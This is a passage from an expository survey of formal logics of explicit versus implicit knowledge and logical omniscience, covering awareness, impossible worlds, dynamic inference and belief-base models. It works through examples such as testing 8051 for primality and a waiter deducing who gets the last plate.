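Halpern and Pucella also apply this to Michael Rabin's 1980 test for prime numbers. Alice has a number n in her data. Her algorithm picks a random number a smaller than n and does a quick calculation with both. If n is prime, every choice of a leads to "Yes". If n is composite, at least half the choices lead to "No". The algorithm is therefore (1, ½)-reliable for "n is prime", and a "Yes" should have weight at least 2/3. Ten runs that all end in "Yes" should have weight at least 1024/1025. A single "No" shows that n is composite.

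However, the definitions give a different result if Alice's number is 8051, which is not prime in any possible state. The weight for "8051 is prime" is therefore 0 whatever her algorithm outputs. Only two of the 8,050 choices of a, 1 and 8050, make Rabin's test output "Yes" for 8051. If Alice picks one of them, the "Yes" ought to mislead her a little, but the model gives it no weight.

The problem is logical omniscience again. To avoid it, Halpern and Pucella add impossible worlds of the kind Hintikka proposed, including one where 8051 is prime. Alice also doesn't know how many choices of a would expose 8051 if it is composite, so they add a world for each possible number above half of the choices. A "Yes" then has weight at least 2/3, as it should.

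### Four models in one notation

By 2005 a modeller could represent explicit knowledge with stored sentences, awareness, algorithms or impossible worlds. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, asked whether the choice matters. They modelled a single agent with a set W of possible worlds and a set W′ of worlds the agent considers possible.

| Model | What it adds | Xφ is true in world w when |
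|---|---|---|
| Stored sentences | A set of sentences C(w) for each world | φ is in C(w) |
| Awareness | A set of sentences A(w) for each world | φ is true in every world in W′, and φ is in A(w) |
| Algorithm | An algorithm | the algorithm outputs "Yes" for φ |
| Impossible worlds | Worlds in W′ that are not in W, each with a list of the sentences true there | φ is true in every world in W′, including the impossible ones |

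The set of sentences true in an impossible world can be any set, so it may include both "there is a hen" and "there is no hen", or neither.

### When the models can represent the same agents

With no further conditions, all four models are equally expressive. Take any finite set F of sentences, however strange, and any consistent description of the agent's surroundings. Each kind of model can then represent an agent in those surroundings who explicitly knows the sentences in F and no others. The proof, which goes back to Heinrich Wansing and to Fagin and colleagues, takes one step for each model:

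- With stored sentences, let C(w) be F.
- With an algorithm, let it output "Yes" for the sentences in F and for nothing else.
- With impossible worlds, let the agent leave open a single world, in which exactly the sentences in F are true.
- With awareness, let W′ be empty and A(w) be F. Every sentence is true in all the worlds the agent leaves open, because there are none, so only the awareness set matters.

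So no law of explicit knowledge holds in all models of any of the four kinds. But the last step is strange, because an agent who considers no world possible implicitly knows everything, including contradictions. That can't happen if W′ contains the worlds the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, since the actual world is always among them.

Suppose the agent must leave open at least one logically possible world, though perhaps not the actual one. Stored sentences and algorithms can still represent any set F, because their definitions of X do not mention worlds. In the other two models, everything the agent explicitly knows must be true in that world, so the agent can no longer explicitly know both p and "not p".

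Awareness and impossible worlds also differ here on whether an agent that explicitly knows that it explicitly knows φ must explicitly know φ. With impossible worlds it must, because Xφ means that φ is true throughout W′, and W′ is the same whichever world we start from. With awareness it need not, because the agent may be aware of φ in the worlds it considers possible but not in the actual one.

The two models also agree if the actual world must be among those the agent leaves open. The only law in either is then Xφ → φ, meaning that whatever the agent explicitly knows is true. In models that use stored sentences or algorithms, the modeller has to impose this law separately, for example by requiring the algorithm to be sound.

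### What probability changes

Now let the agent assign a probability to each world in W′. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds where it is true. W′ must contain at least one world to receive probability, so the construction with an empty W′ no longer works.

In an awareness model, every world is logically possible, so the ordinary laws of probability hold. Equivalent sentences have the same probability, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation sum to 1. The agent may be unaware of these equations, but it can never explicitly know that one of them is false. If the worlds also respect arithmetic, "8051 is prime" has probability 0, however little arithmetic the agent has done.

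In a model with impossible worlds, an agent can give "8051 is prime" probability 1/3. If the agent gives probability 1/4 to a world in which neither φ nor "not φ" is true, and the rest to ordinary worlds, the probabilities of φ and "not φ" add up to 3/4, though the probabilities of the worlds still add up to 1. Halpern and Pucella prove that, if the agent may rule out every logically possible world, the only constraint on the probability of a single sentence is that it lies between 0 and 1.

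Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, had already suggested that impossible worlds are more expressive than awareness here, and pointed out that theories of rational choice inherit omniscience from the models of belief they use. Which model is better depends on what the probabilities represent. If they are objective chances, equivalent sentences should have equal probabilities whether or not anyone notices the equivalence, and awareness gives the right result. If they are the agent's own estimates, they may well differ for two sentences that the agent doesn't recognise as equivalent. This is what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

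Still, a theory that allows any estimates explains little about reasoning. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) seeks a middle course by replacing classical consequence with weaker relations that are easier to compute. An agent's probabilities then have to respect only the deductions a realistic agent could make.

### Choosing a model by the source of the agent's limits

Where the models are equally expressive, a modeller can't choose between them by which formulas they can make true. All of them can make "Alice does not explicitly know that 8051 is composite" true, but the reason she doesn't know it differs from model to model. Halpern and Pucella recommend choosing the model in which that reason matches the actual source of the agent's ignorance.

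If the agent has never come across a concept, awareness is the natural model, with the agent aware of exactly the sentences built from concepts it has. If the agent lacks computing power and the modeller knows its method, an algorithm is better, such as Konolige's or Pucella's rules of inference. If the modeller doesn't know the method, awareness may be the better model even though the limits are computational. For example, Alice may wonder whether Eve has decrypted a message without knowing how Eve would do it. Alice can include both worlds where Eve is aware of the contents and worlds where Eve is not, and give each group a probability.

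The fourth case is Alice's uncertainty about prime numbers. Suppose that she is interested in 8051 and 8053, and has not tested either. There are four combinations:

| World | 8051 | 8053 | Consistent with arithmetic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prime | prime | no |
| 2 | prime | composite | no |
| 3 | composite | prime | yes |
| 4 | composite | composite | no |

Alice knows that only one of these worlds is really possible, but she can't compute which, so she leaves all four open. With k numbers there would be 2ᵏ worlds. The modeller also specifies a quick test that removes worlds Alice can easily recognise as impossible, such as any in which 3 is composite. When Alice finds that 8051 is 83 × 97, the modeller strengthens the test so that it removes worlds 1 and 2. The standard model of knowledge could not represent a discovery that rules out worlds in this way.

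The other models can represent the same ignorance, but less naturally. An awareness model needs only world 3, with the sentences about the two numbers missing from Alice's awareness set. It correctly represents her as unable to compute the answer, but not as considering it possible that 8051 is prime. With an algorithm, the modeller must choose a primality test, and "Alice knows that 8053 is prime" then means only that this test outputs "Yes". A list of stored sentences leaves out the answers without explaining why.

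This seems right as advice, but the impossible worlds still need an explanation, because it is unclear how Alice can conceive of a world in which 8051 is prime if she understands multiplication. Halpern and Pucella answer that people describe worlds by a few conditions rather than picturing them in full detail, and that in this case the description leaves out how multiplication works.

They give a second example, in which a world contradicts itself. Suppose one rule in a rulebook permits students to do something and another forbids faculty to do it. Someone who lists the possible cases and simply applies the rules to each will include a person who is both a student and a member of faculty. That person is both permitted and forbidden to do it, so the world is impossible, but whoever listed the cases hasn't noticed.

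The prime number example removes much less omniscience than the rulebook does. Each of the four worlds obeys the laws of "and", "or" and "not", so Alice still knows every propositional tautology about the two numbers. Adding unrestricted worlds would remove that knowledge too, but it could also leave her unable to make the simplest deductions. Bjerring argues in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* that such incompetent agents are easy to model this way, and that it is much harder to model an agent who is imperfect but still has some logical ability. In the 2007 construction, solving that problem depends on the test that removes worlds, which the modeller must choose and then strengthen as Alice's calculations progress.

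## From 2008: observing and inferring as two kinds of event

A state in Pucella's logic describes a single moment, so nobody in a model learns anything. To represent Alice finding the factors of 8051 in the 2007 construction, the modeller has to replace one model with another. Johan van Benthem, a logician at Amsterdam and Stanford, wanted logic to describe the events that change what people know, and to treat hearing an answer and drawing a conclusion equally as such events.

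In *Logic and Reasoning*, van Benthem (2007) recounts explaining the idea to children of about eight at a science lecture, using a scene in a restaurant. You have ordered fish, your father meat and your mother the vegetarian dish, and a new waiter arrives with the three plates. The children predicted that he would ask who has the fish, and then who has the meat. Then a girl called out that he would not ask anything more.

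The plates can go to three people in six ways:

| World | You | Father | Mother | Deleted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fish | meat | vegetarian | |
| 2 | fish | vegetarian | meat | second answer |
| 3 | meat | fish | vegetarian | first answer |
| 4 | meat | vegetarian | fish | first answer |
| 5 | vegetarian | fish | meat | first answer |
| 6 | vegetarian | meat | fish | first answer |

The first answer leaves two worlds and the second leaves one. By the definition of K, the waiter now knows that your mother has the vegetarian dish. He still has to combine the two answers before he can set down the last plate, but this inference removes no world, because only one is left. In a footnote to a café version of the story in *Logic, Rational Agency, and Intelligent Interaction*, van Benthem says that the inference also produces new information, though surely of a different kind from the answers,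 and that a model of it would need sentences as well as worlds.

### Announcements that delete worlds

Logicians already had a good theory of the answers. Public announcement logic, which J. A. Plaza began in 1989, adds an operator for events to the logic of K. Write !P for the event in which everyone learns, from a completely reliable source, that P is true. Then:

> [!P]φ is true in a world when, if P is true there, φ is true there after the worlds where P is false are deleted.

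The central law of the system relates knowledge after the event to knowledge before it:

> [!P]Kφ ↔ (P → K(P → [!P]φ))

Before the second answer, worlds 1 and 2 are left. In both, if your father has the meat, your mother has the vegetarian dish, so the waiter already knows this conditional. By the law, once he hears that your father has the meat, he will know that your mother has the vegetarian dish. Similar laws cover "not", "and" and simple facts. Applying them repeatedly turns any sentence about announcements into an equivalent one that uses only K and no announcements. Logicians also use this translation to prove that the system is complete.

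The law assumes that agents remember what they knew, but real events can make them forget. In van Benthem's example, someone may know now that he gets boring after drinking, but after drinking he no longer knows that he is boring.

An announcement can also make itself false. Suppose somebody tells the waiter, "You don't know it, but the boy has the fish." This is true when the waiter hears it, but becomes false because he then knows who has the fish. Such sentences, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, caused trouble when logicians began to store announcements as explicit knowledge.

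### Seeing and realising

The event of inference came next. In the system of van Benthem (2008), in *Merging Observation and Access in Dynamic Logic*, each world comes with a set of true sentences that the agent has explicitly available. The set is the same in all the worlds the agent cannot distinguish, and Xφ is true when φ belongs to it. Two kinds of event can then change the model:

- A bare observation of φ deletes the worlds where φ is false and leaves the set of sentences alone.
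- A realisation of φ adds φ to the set and leaves the worlds alone. It is possible only if Kφ is already true.

English has a similar distinction. "Isolde saw a pirate ship land" can be true even if she had no idea whose ship it was, but "Isolde saw that a pirate ship was landing" cannot. In the second case she observes and realises at once, and the system treats this as a bare observation followed by a realisation.

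According to van Benthem, the distribution principle, which takes K(φ → ψ) and Kφ to Kψ, only entitles the agent to realise that ψ. Realising it is a further event that may never happen, so people misread the principle when they take it to mean that agents draw every conclusion.

But this is very permissive, because an agent can realise anything she implicitly knows in one event, whatever deduction it would take. If arithmetic holds in every world of the model, the student in the contest can realise that 8051 is 83 × 97 as easily as the waiter realises where the last plate goes. The paper concedes that logical omniscience "still lurks just below the surface", and says that a better account would have to include the agent's rules of inference in the model.

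### The waiter's rules

Velázquez-Quesada (2009), in *Inference and update*, did this. Each world in his model has a stock of sentences and also a set of rules, and both are the same in worlds the agent cannot distinguish. The sentences in the stock must be true, and the rules must preserve truth. Xφ is true when φ is in the stock, and K has its usual definition. There are two main operations:

Observing φ deletes every world where φ is false and adds φ to the stock in the worlds that remain. If the agent has a rule and all its premises, applying the rule adds its conclusion to the stock and deletes no worlds.

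An observation needs only to be true, while an inference also needs materials that the agent already has.

The waiter needs three rules. (Velázquez-Quesada writes them with an arrow, but ▷ does the same work.)

1. you have fish ▷ you do not have vegetarian
2. father has meat ▷ father does not have vegetarian
3. you do not have vegetarian, father does not have vegetarian ▷ mother has vegetarian

All three preserve truth in all six worlds, since each person gets one dish and each dish goes to one person. The evening then runs as follows, with V for "your mother has the vegetarian dish":

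| Event | Worlds left | Added to the stock | KV | XV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | | no | no |
| Observes "you have fish" | 2 | you have fish | no | no |
| Observes "father has meat" | 1 | father has meat | yes | no |
| Applies rule 1 | 1 | you do not have vegetarian | yes | no |
| Applies rule 2 | 1 | father does not have vegetarian | yes | no |
| Applies rule 3 | 1 | mother has vegetarian | yes | yes |

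In this model, the waiter explicitly knows only what he has derived so far. In Pucella's, a waiter with the same rules who had observed the same two answers would explicitly know V at once, because Pucella counts whatever the rules can derive as explicit knowledge.

An agent can also observe a rule, which deletes the worlds where the rule leads from true premises to a false conclusion and adds the rule to the agent's set. Konolige's algebra student can therefore acquire her missing rule when somebody teaches it to her, whereas in Pucella's logic she needed to have it from the start.

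Ho and Jago had each earlier modelled steps of reasoning as moves from one world to another. Velázquez-Quesada objects that such a model needs extra conditions to guarantee that applying a rule has exactly one result, and that an observation might delete the world to which an available inference should lead. Treating inference as an operation on the whole model guarantees exactly one result.

### Counting the steps

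Since every inference is now a separate event, we can measure how long the waiter takes to reach a conclusion. If each rule he applies takes one unit of time, he needs three units after the second answer to work out the last plate. In Ho's notation, Kⁿφ means that the agent can establish φ within n units of time, so K³V is true right after the second answer but K²V is not.

He can do better by preparing. Velázquez-Quesada includes operations that combine rules, and one of them, called cut, joins two rules when the conclusion of the first is a premise of the second. On his way to the table, the waiter can cut rule 1 into rule 3, and then rule 2 into the result. This gives him

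> you have fish, father has meat ▷ mother has vegetarian

Now he needs only one inference after the second answer, so K¹V is true. If a cut also takes one unit of reasoning, he does three units either way, but your family now waits for only one of them. If your family comes back next week and orders the same dishes, the prepared waiter needs one unit again and the unprepared one needs three.

The logic doesn't assign an amount of effort to each inference or limit the total, so an agent can apply as many rules as she likes between two observations. Assigning the same effort to every step would also be a poor measure of difficulty. Velázquez-Quesada remarks that some theorems are straightforward and others are not, and that we can't tell which from the length of the proof.

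One reason is that the right rules are already built into the events in the table. A waiter who has every rule of these two kinds has 27, of which 18 take a dish away from a person and 9 assign a dish by elimination. The logic leaves the modeller to pick the useful three. For three plates the choice hardly matters, but in the contest problem it is nearly all of the work, and counting only the steps in the final derivation leaves out the student's twenty-two failed divisions. A realistic measure of the effort an inference takes would have to include the search for it.

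### Thinking of something and forgetting it

Both systems allow only plain facts in the stock, because sentences like Moore's can become false when stored. If the waiter stored "I do not know who has the fish, but the boy does", the sentence would be false as soon as he stored it. The restriction also excludes ordinary knowledge about one's own knowledge, which Pucella's terms could express.

*Inference, Promotion, and the Dynamics of Awareness*, a later paper by van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada, returns to awareness logic instead of giving the agent a stock of known sentences. It reads the awareness set as the sentences the agent has in mind, so she explicitly knows whatever she both implicitly knows and has in mind. It adds events that can change this set as well as the worlds. Considering φ adds it to the set, and neglecting φ removes it.

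Suppose Zoe hears clucking, which leaves w1 (hen and dog) and w2 (hen only), but she is thinking of something else.

| Event | Worlds left | In mind | Explicitly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | w1, w2 | nothing | nothing |
| Considers "there is a hen" | w1, w2 | hen | hen |
| Considers "I explicitly know there is a hen" | w1, w2 | hen; I know hen | both |
| Observes that there is a dog, and considers it | w1 | hen; I know hen; dog | all three |
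| Neglects "there is a hen" | w1 | I know hen; dog | dog |

In the last row she still has "I explicitly know there is a hen" in mind, but the sentence has become false, so she does not know it. Because the definition recomputes explicit knowledge after each event, the restriction to plain facts is unnecessary and agents can forget. By contrast, in Pucella's logic neither extra observations nor any other event can remove explicit knowledge.

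The later system brings back the old difficulty with awareness, because a student who merely wonders whether 8051 is composite counts as knowing that it is. The two logicians call this a drawback. They write that someone can ponder a conclusion that follows from what she knows and still fail to see that it is true, so explicit knowledge may be more than implicit knowledge plus attention. The 2009 system describes the waiter better, because he still has to make an inference after the second answer. The later system is better for attention and forgetting.

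### Events that other people miss

The answers in the restaurant are public, but the waiter reasons privately, so your family learns of his inference only when he sets down the last plate without asking.

The simplest version of the joint system wrongly implies that if one agent considers a sentence, every other agent implicitly knows that she has it in mind. A technique by Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki fixes this by treating events the same way as worlds. A model now contains several possible events and specifies which ones each agent mistakes for which. When the waiter privately considers where the plate goes, there are two events, one in which he does so and one in which nothing happens. He can tell which is taking place, but you think it is the second. Afterwards you wrongly believe that he has not thought of it, so K has to stand for a belief that can be false.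 The same technique can represent an agent who forgets a sentence without noticing. She no longer has it in mind, but she implicitly believes that she does.

These models still assume that all agents share a clock. After an event, an agent confuses two worlds only if she confused the worlds they came from and also confuses the two events that led to them. So even when she misses what happened, she compares only histories with the same number of events. Event models make it easy to represent that Alice doesn't know what Eve has just done, but in a network without a common clock, Alice also doesn't know how many actions Eve has had time to take.

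Suppose that an alarm sounds at 12:01 whenever there is a fire in the yard at noon. At 12:05 Zoe has heard nothing. If she has a clock, she knows that there was no fire at noon. Without a clock, she doesn't know this, because her observations are the same as they were at noon, when a fire could have been starting. With a clock, she gains knowledge merely because time passes, without anyone announcing anything.

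Pucella's logic does not solve this case. It does not represent time, and when agents' observations grow at different rates, we need a rule for which moments to compare. For example, if Alice has no clock, she cannot distinguish the moment after she sends the message from any later moment before her next observation. Her guarantee that Eve cannot deduce the secret, Kₐ¬Xₑ(has(m)), is therefore true only if Eve cannot deduce it at any of those moments, including the last, when Eve may have intercepted much more.

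### Two styles of designing a logic

Van Benthem's *Implicit and Explicit Stances in Logic* later used "implicit" and "explicit" differently, for two ways of designing a logic. An explicit system adds new operators to classical logic and keeps the old laws. An implicit system adds no operators but changes what "not", "or" and "if" mean, or what counts as a valid conclusion, and the new subject shows up as a failure of old laws. On van Benthem's classification, ordinary epistemic logic and Pucella's logic are both explicit, although K stands for implicit knowledge in both.

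His main example of the implicit style is intuitionistic logic, which grew out of the study of constructive proof. One can read its models as stages of an inquiry, where a sentence established at one stage stays established at all later ones. "Not φ" is true at a stage when no later stage establishes φ. Both styles can represent questions whose answers we do not know. In epistemic logic "φ or not φ" is always true, but "Kφ or K¬φ" may be false. In intuitionistic logic "φ or not φ" itself can fail, at a stage where the inquiry has not yet established φ but still might.

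The waiter's position after the second answer also has an intuitionistic counterpart in an inquiry with two stages, where only the second establishes V. At the first stage "not V" is false, because V will be established. "Not not V" is therefore true there, but V is not, so the classical law that "not not V" implies V fails. The inquiry can end in only one way, so moving to the second stage rules nothing out. Van Benthem suggests that this move is an act of becoming aware, which he had treated as a separate kind of event in 2008. Intuitionistic logic has no symbol for this act, which can be noticed only through the failure of the classical law.

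Announcements also have an implicit counterpart. In Frank Veltman's update semantics, the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to a set of worlds, and "and" means roughly "and then". "Your mother might have the fish, and she has the vegetarian dish" is acceptable because the first half is true until the second half is heard. The sentence is inconsistent in the reverse order. Public announcement logic can represent the same effect of order while keeping the classical meaning of "and".

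Van Benthem argues that philosophers have drawn strong conclusions by looking at only one of the styles. Some hold, for example, that there are several rival relations of logical consequence. Many of these relations turn out to be ordinary consequence once a logician adds operators for belief and for taking in new information. He allows that there may still be a choice between different extensions of classical logic, but he finds this form of pluralism much less striking.

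He also admits several limits. He gives no formal definition of the contrast, and some systems, such as intuitionistic logics with modal operators, have features of both styles. The comparison needs a class of models that both logics can share, so it works less well for logics that come from rules of proof. Describing one style as leaving the old laws alone takes classical logic as the starting point, and an intuitionist could reverse the description. In a January 2016 draft, van Benthem admitted to "a small personal bias occasionally toward explicit paradigms".

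The hardest question he leaves open is when two logics are really the same. Kurt Gödel found a way to translate formulas so that a formula is a theorem of intuitionistic logic exactly when its translation is a theorem of S4. This translation does not work for S5, the usual logic of K. Update semantics and public announcement logic can each be translated into S5 and back, but they may still be different systems. If we restrict which announcements can be made, and in what order, as the rules of a conversation or an experiment might, the laws of public announcement logic change and its translation into S5 no longer works. It is unclear whether such a restriction even makes sense for update semantics.

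## 2018 to 2026: defining one kind of knowledge from the other

Pucella's logic defines explicit and implicit knowledge from the same set of observations. Later work has taken one as given and defined the other from it. Emiliano Lorini starts from the sentences an agent stores and uses them to determine which worlds the agent considers possible. Yudai Kubono and Satoshi Tojo start from the worlds an agent cannot tell apart, and argue that explicit knowledge needs a coarser grouping of worlds than implicit knowledge does.

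### Worlds built from stored sentences

Lorini (2018), in *In Praise of Belief Bases*, objects that in models of Hintikka's kind, the modeller supplies an agent's possible worlds without explaining where they come from. He thinks this makes the models too remote from the work of designing a robot or a conversational program.

In Lorini's own models, a state consists of the facts that are true in it and a belief base for each agent. A belief base is the set of sentences the agent stores, before any deduction. These sentences can be about the surroundings or about what some agent stores. Lorini writes Eα for "the agent explicitly believes α" and Iφ for "the agent implicitly believes φ". Both are beliefs rather than knowledge because a stored sentence can be false.

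Eα is true in a state s when α belongs to the agent's belief base in s. A state t is possible for the agent in s when every sentence in that belief base is true in t. Iφ is true in s when φ is true in every state of the context that is possible for the agent in s.

The context is a set of states that the modeller chooses. It contains the states compatible with the agents' common ground, the information they commonly believe to be true. Stored sentences may not contain I, since the definition would then be circular. The possible states would depend on what agents implicitly believe, and those beliefs would depend on the possible states.

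Lorini's example has two agents, and we can set it in Zoe's yard, where there is a hen and a dog. Zoe stores "there is a hen" and "Max explicitly believes that there is a hen". Her neighbour Max stores only "there is a hen". Their common ground is that if there is a hen, there is a dog.

| Agent | True in every state the agent considers possible | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Zoe | There is a hen, there is a dog, and Max stores "there is a hen" | What else Max stores |
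| Max | There is a hen and there is a dog | What Zoe stores |

Both implicitly believe that there is a dog, though neither has stored it. Zoe also implicitly believes that Max implicitly believes it, because in every state she considers possible, Max stores "there is a hen", which together with the common ground implies that there is a dog. Max does not implicitly believe the same about Zoe. He considers it possible that her belief base is empty, in which case she would consider a yard with no animals possible.

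Both agents implicitly believe the regularity about the hen and the dog because it is true throughout the context, though neither stores it. For the same reason, each implicitly believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. The common ground has the same effect here as deleting w2 and w3 from Zoe's four worlds did in the standard model. The common ground can be wrong, since Lorini does not require the actual state to belong to the context. If the yard held a hen and no dog, Zoe and Max would both implicitly believe something false.

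### Why stored sentences are not observations

In Pucella's logic, two states are indistinguishable when the agent has the same observations in both, regardless of what those observations mean. In Lorini's logic, only the meaning of the stored sentences matters, because a state is possible whenever it makes them true, even if the agent's own belief base in that state is quite different.

Suppose that in Lorini's logic Zoe stores "there is a hen" and nothing else. In some of the states possible for her, there is a hen but she stores nothing, so she doesn't implicitly believe that she explicitly believes there is a hen. She can gain this belief only by storing another sentence, "I explicitly believe that there is a hen". In Pucella's logic, an agent that explicitly knows something always implicitly knows that it does. Lorini left introspection out because logicians disagree about it, and suggests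 adding it later as an axiom.

The smoke alarm example also has a different result here. Suppose the common ground is that if there is a fire, the agent stores "the alarm is sounding". In the silent state the agent's belief base is empty, so every state in the context is possible, including one with a fire. The agent therefore does not implicitly believe that there is no fire, whereas in Pucella's logic it implicitly knows this. To rule out a fire using the common ground, it would need to store "I do not explicitly believe that the alarm is sounding".

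One advantage is that adding a sentence to the belief base can only reduce the number of possible states, so an agent that stores more never loses an implicit belief as long as the context stays the same. In Pucella's logic, by contrast, a new observation can destroy implicit knowledge, as the sound of the alarm does.

So I describes what follows from the contents of an agent's memory, and K describes what follows from the fact that the agent is in its current state. The two differ in Rosenschein's example of the wire. When the wire is high, it carries the information that there is a hen in the yard, but it stores no sentences, so by Lorini's definition it would implicitly believe only what already follows from the common ground.

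### What the belief-base logic proves

Implicit belief obeys distribution and generalisation, and an agent never implicitly believes both φ and "not φ". This last law requires that, in every state, each agent has at least one possible state in the context. The modeller therefore has to leave out states where, for example, Max stores both "there is a hen" and "there is no hen".

One more axiom, Eα → Iα, connects the two kinds of belief. It holds because a state is possible for the agent only if all the stored sentences are true in it. Explicit belief has no laws of its own. An agent can store "there is a hen and a dog" without storing "there is a hen", which Levesque's logic does not allow. Konolige's agents believe whatever their rules derive from their base sentences, but Lorini's agents explicitly believe only the base sentences.

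Lorini uses a looser kind of model to prove that these axioms are complete. The modeller chooses the worlds each agent leaves open, and the only requirement is that the agent's stored sentences are true in all of them, so the agent may leave open fewer worlds than its sentences allow. Lorini then converts any finite model of this kind into one where the stored sentences determine exactly which worlds are open, by giving each agent, in each world, one more stored sentence. This sentence is a new symbol that is true in only the worlds the agent leaves open there. Formulas without the new symbols keep their truth values.

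The same formulas can therefore be true whether the worlds come from the sentences or the modeller supplies them separately. No law of the logic distinguishes the two cases, so the reasons for starting with the belief base have to be practical. The best reason is probably size. An agent with no information about fifty simple sentences leaves open more than a quadrillion combinations of truth values, too many to list, but its belief base may contain only a few lines.

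An algorithm can also decide whether a formula of the logic can be true. If a formula with n subformulas can be true, it is true in some model with at most 2ⁿ worlds, and only finitely many such models need checking. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for the logic of K alone with several agents.

The proof translates the logic into Fagin and Halpern's logic of awareness. To turn a belief-base model into an awareness model, Lorini uses each belief base as the awareness set. To turn an awareness model into a belief-base model, he puts into the belief base every sentence that the agent both implicitly believes and is aware of. A formula can be true in one kind of model exactly when its translation can be true in the other, so Lorini's logic is in effect awareness logic without a symbol for awareness.

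Economists have also derived implicit knowledge from explicit knowledge. Their standard models of unawareness, developed by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, use several sets of states with different vocabularies. A model of Zoe's yard would have four states that describe both animals, two that describe only the hen, two that describe only the dog, and an empty description that mentions neither. Someone who has never thought about the dog reasons with the states that describe only the hen. These models contained explicit knowledge and awareness but no implicit knowledge. In *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023), Belardinelli and Schipper show how to derive it. They also give a variant that starts from implicit knowledge and awareness instead, and prove that the economists' models and Fagin and Halpern's are equivalent.

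### A conclusion without its premises

All of these constructions keep the idea that explicit knowledge is whatever an agent implicitly knows and is aware of. Kubono and Tojo reject this idea in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*.

They accept that the idea works for simple cases. Someone reading a cookbook knows the colour of her smartphone but isn't thinking about it, and as soon as anyone asks, she can answer. Their objection concerns knowledge that depends on inference. The awareness definition makes the following formula true in every model:

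> (Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → (Aψ → Xψ)

If an agent implicitly knows φ and "if φ then ψ", she needs only to be aware of ψ to know it explicitly, even if she is unaware of φ. Kubono and Tojo hold that an agent who claims to know something by inference must have inferred it only from sentences she is aware of.

Their example is an exam question about a triangle DAC, in which angle x is one of the two angles at A and C. The question is whether x is 30 degrees. The last step of the proof needs three premises:

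- The sides DA and DC are equal.
- The angles at A and C add up to 60 degrees.
- Angles opposite equal sides are equal.

Two students, a and b, have learned all the geometry they need and can see the diagram. Student a has everything in mind. Student b isn't thinking of the theorem that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two opposite interior angles. That theorem gives the second premise, so she never derives that premise.

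Both students implicitly know that x is 30 degrees, because it follows from things they implicitly know. Both are aware of the sentence "x is 30 degrees", because the question contains it. Under the awareness definition, b therefore explicitly knows the answer, even though she is stuck.

### Merging worlds that look alike

To block this conclusion, Kubono and Tojo let unawareness affect which worlds an agent can tell apart. Their model has three worlds, of which w is the actual one:

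| World | DA = DC | The two angles add up to 60° | Angles opposite equal sides are equal | x = 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | true | true | true | true |
| v | true | false | true | true |
| u | true | false | true | false |

The students' information distinguishes w from the other two worlds but not v from u. In w, both students therefore implicitly know all four sentences. In v, the second premise is false, so the proof fails, and neither student has any information that settles x.

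Student a is aware of all four sentences. Student b is aware of all except the one about the sum of the angles. (One line of the paper names DA = DC as the missing sentence, but the sets in the model leave out the sum.) The definition of explicit knowledge then uses two relations between worlds:

Two worlds look alike to an agent when she is aware of the same simple sentences in both and each of those sentences has the same truth value in both. Xφ is true in a world w when she is aware of φ in w and φ is true in every world she can reach from w in any number of steps, where each step goes to a world that looks like the last one to her or that her information does not separate from it.

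Worlds w and v look alike to student b because they differ only in the sum of the angles, and her information does not separate v from u. She can therefore get from w to v to u, where x is not 30 degrees, so she does not explicitly know the answer. No two of the worlds look alike to student a, and her information separates w from the others. She cannot get from w to any other world, so she explicitly knows that x is 30 degrees.

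Explicit knowledge still implies both implicit knowledge and awareness, but the two together no longer imply explicit knowledge. Since K and A keep their old meanings, a modeller can still write the older notion as Kφ ∧ Aφ, and the new logic contains Fagin and Halpern's. The older logic cannot express the new X, since Kubono and Tojo give two models that agree on all of its formulas but disagree about X.

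The logic also distinguishes two kinds of knowledge that an agent does not have in mind. The colour of the smartphone becomes explicit as soon as its owner thinks of it. Student b is already thinking of the sentence about x, and it remains implicit until she becomes aware of something else. In general, implicit knowledge is certain to become explicit only when the agent is aware of every simple sentence in the language. (This also requires that no two worlds agree on all the simple sentences, which the formal definition does not guarantee.)

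### Testing the new definition

The conclusion about student b depends entirely on world v, which breaks the laws of geometry. If DA equals DC, angles opposite equal sides are equal, and x is 30 degrees, then the two angles must add up to 60. Kubono and Tojo allow such worlds because they treat theorems of geometry as ordinary sentences, not as logical truths. If the modeller leaves v out as impossible, only w and u remain. These don't look alike to b, because they differ in the sentence about x, which she is aware of, and her information also separates them. She then explicitly knows the answer again. So the definition needs impossible worlds, as Halpern and Pucella's treatment of prime numbers did, but it doesn't specify which ones to include.

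The definition can also rule out too much. Suppose Zoe can hear the hen only when the window is open, and she has never thought about the window.

| Hen | Window | What Zoe hears |
|---|---|---|
| yes | open | clucking |
| yes | closed | silence |
| no | open | silence |
| no | closed | silence |

The window is open and Zoe hears clucking. Her information rules out every world but the first, so she implicitly knows that there is a hen, and she is thinking about the hen. But the second world looks the same to her as the first, because the two differ only in the window. In the second world she hears nothing, so her information there does not rule out the third, which has no hen. By the new definition, she therefore does not explicitly know that there is a hen, even though she hears it.

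A modeller can repair this by adding the sentence "Zoe hears clucking" and making her aware of it. The first two worlds then no longer look alike. Pucella's logic has this built in, since an agent always explicitly knows what it has observed. Kubono and Tojo's logic has no operator for observation, so it allows an agent to be unaware of what she observes.

The new definition does not remove the other main source of omniscience. If an agent explicitly knows φ, and φ logically implies ψ, she explicitly knows ψ as soon as she is aware of it. She also explicitly knows every logical truth she is aware of, however long it is. Kubono and Tojo mention a chess player who knows the rules perfectly and has a checkmate available but does not notice it. They say they do not intend their notion of awareness to cover such a case, because the player's difficulty is the size of the search. The student testing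 8051 for divisors has the same difficulty, and the new definition handles her case no better than the old one did.

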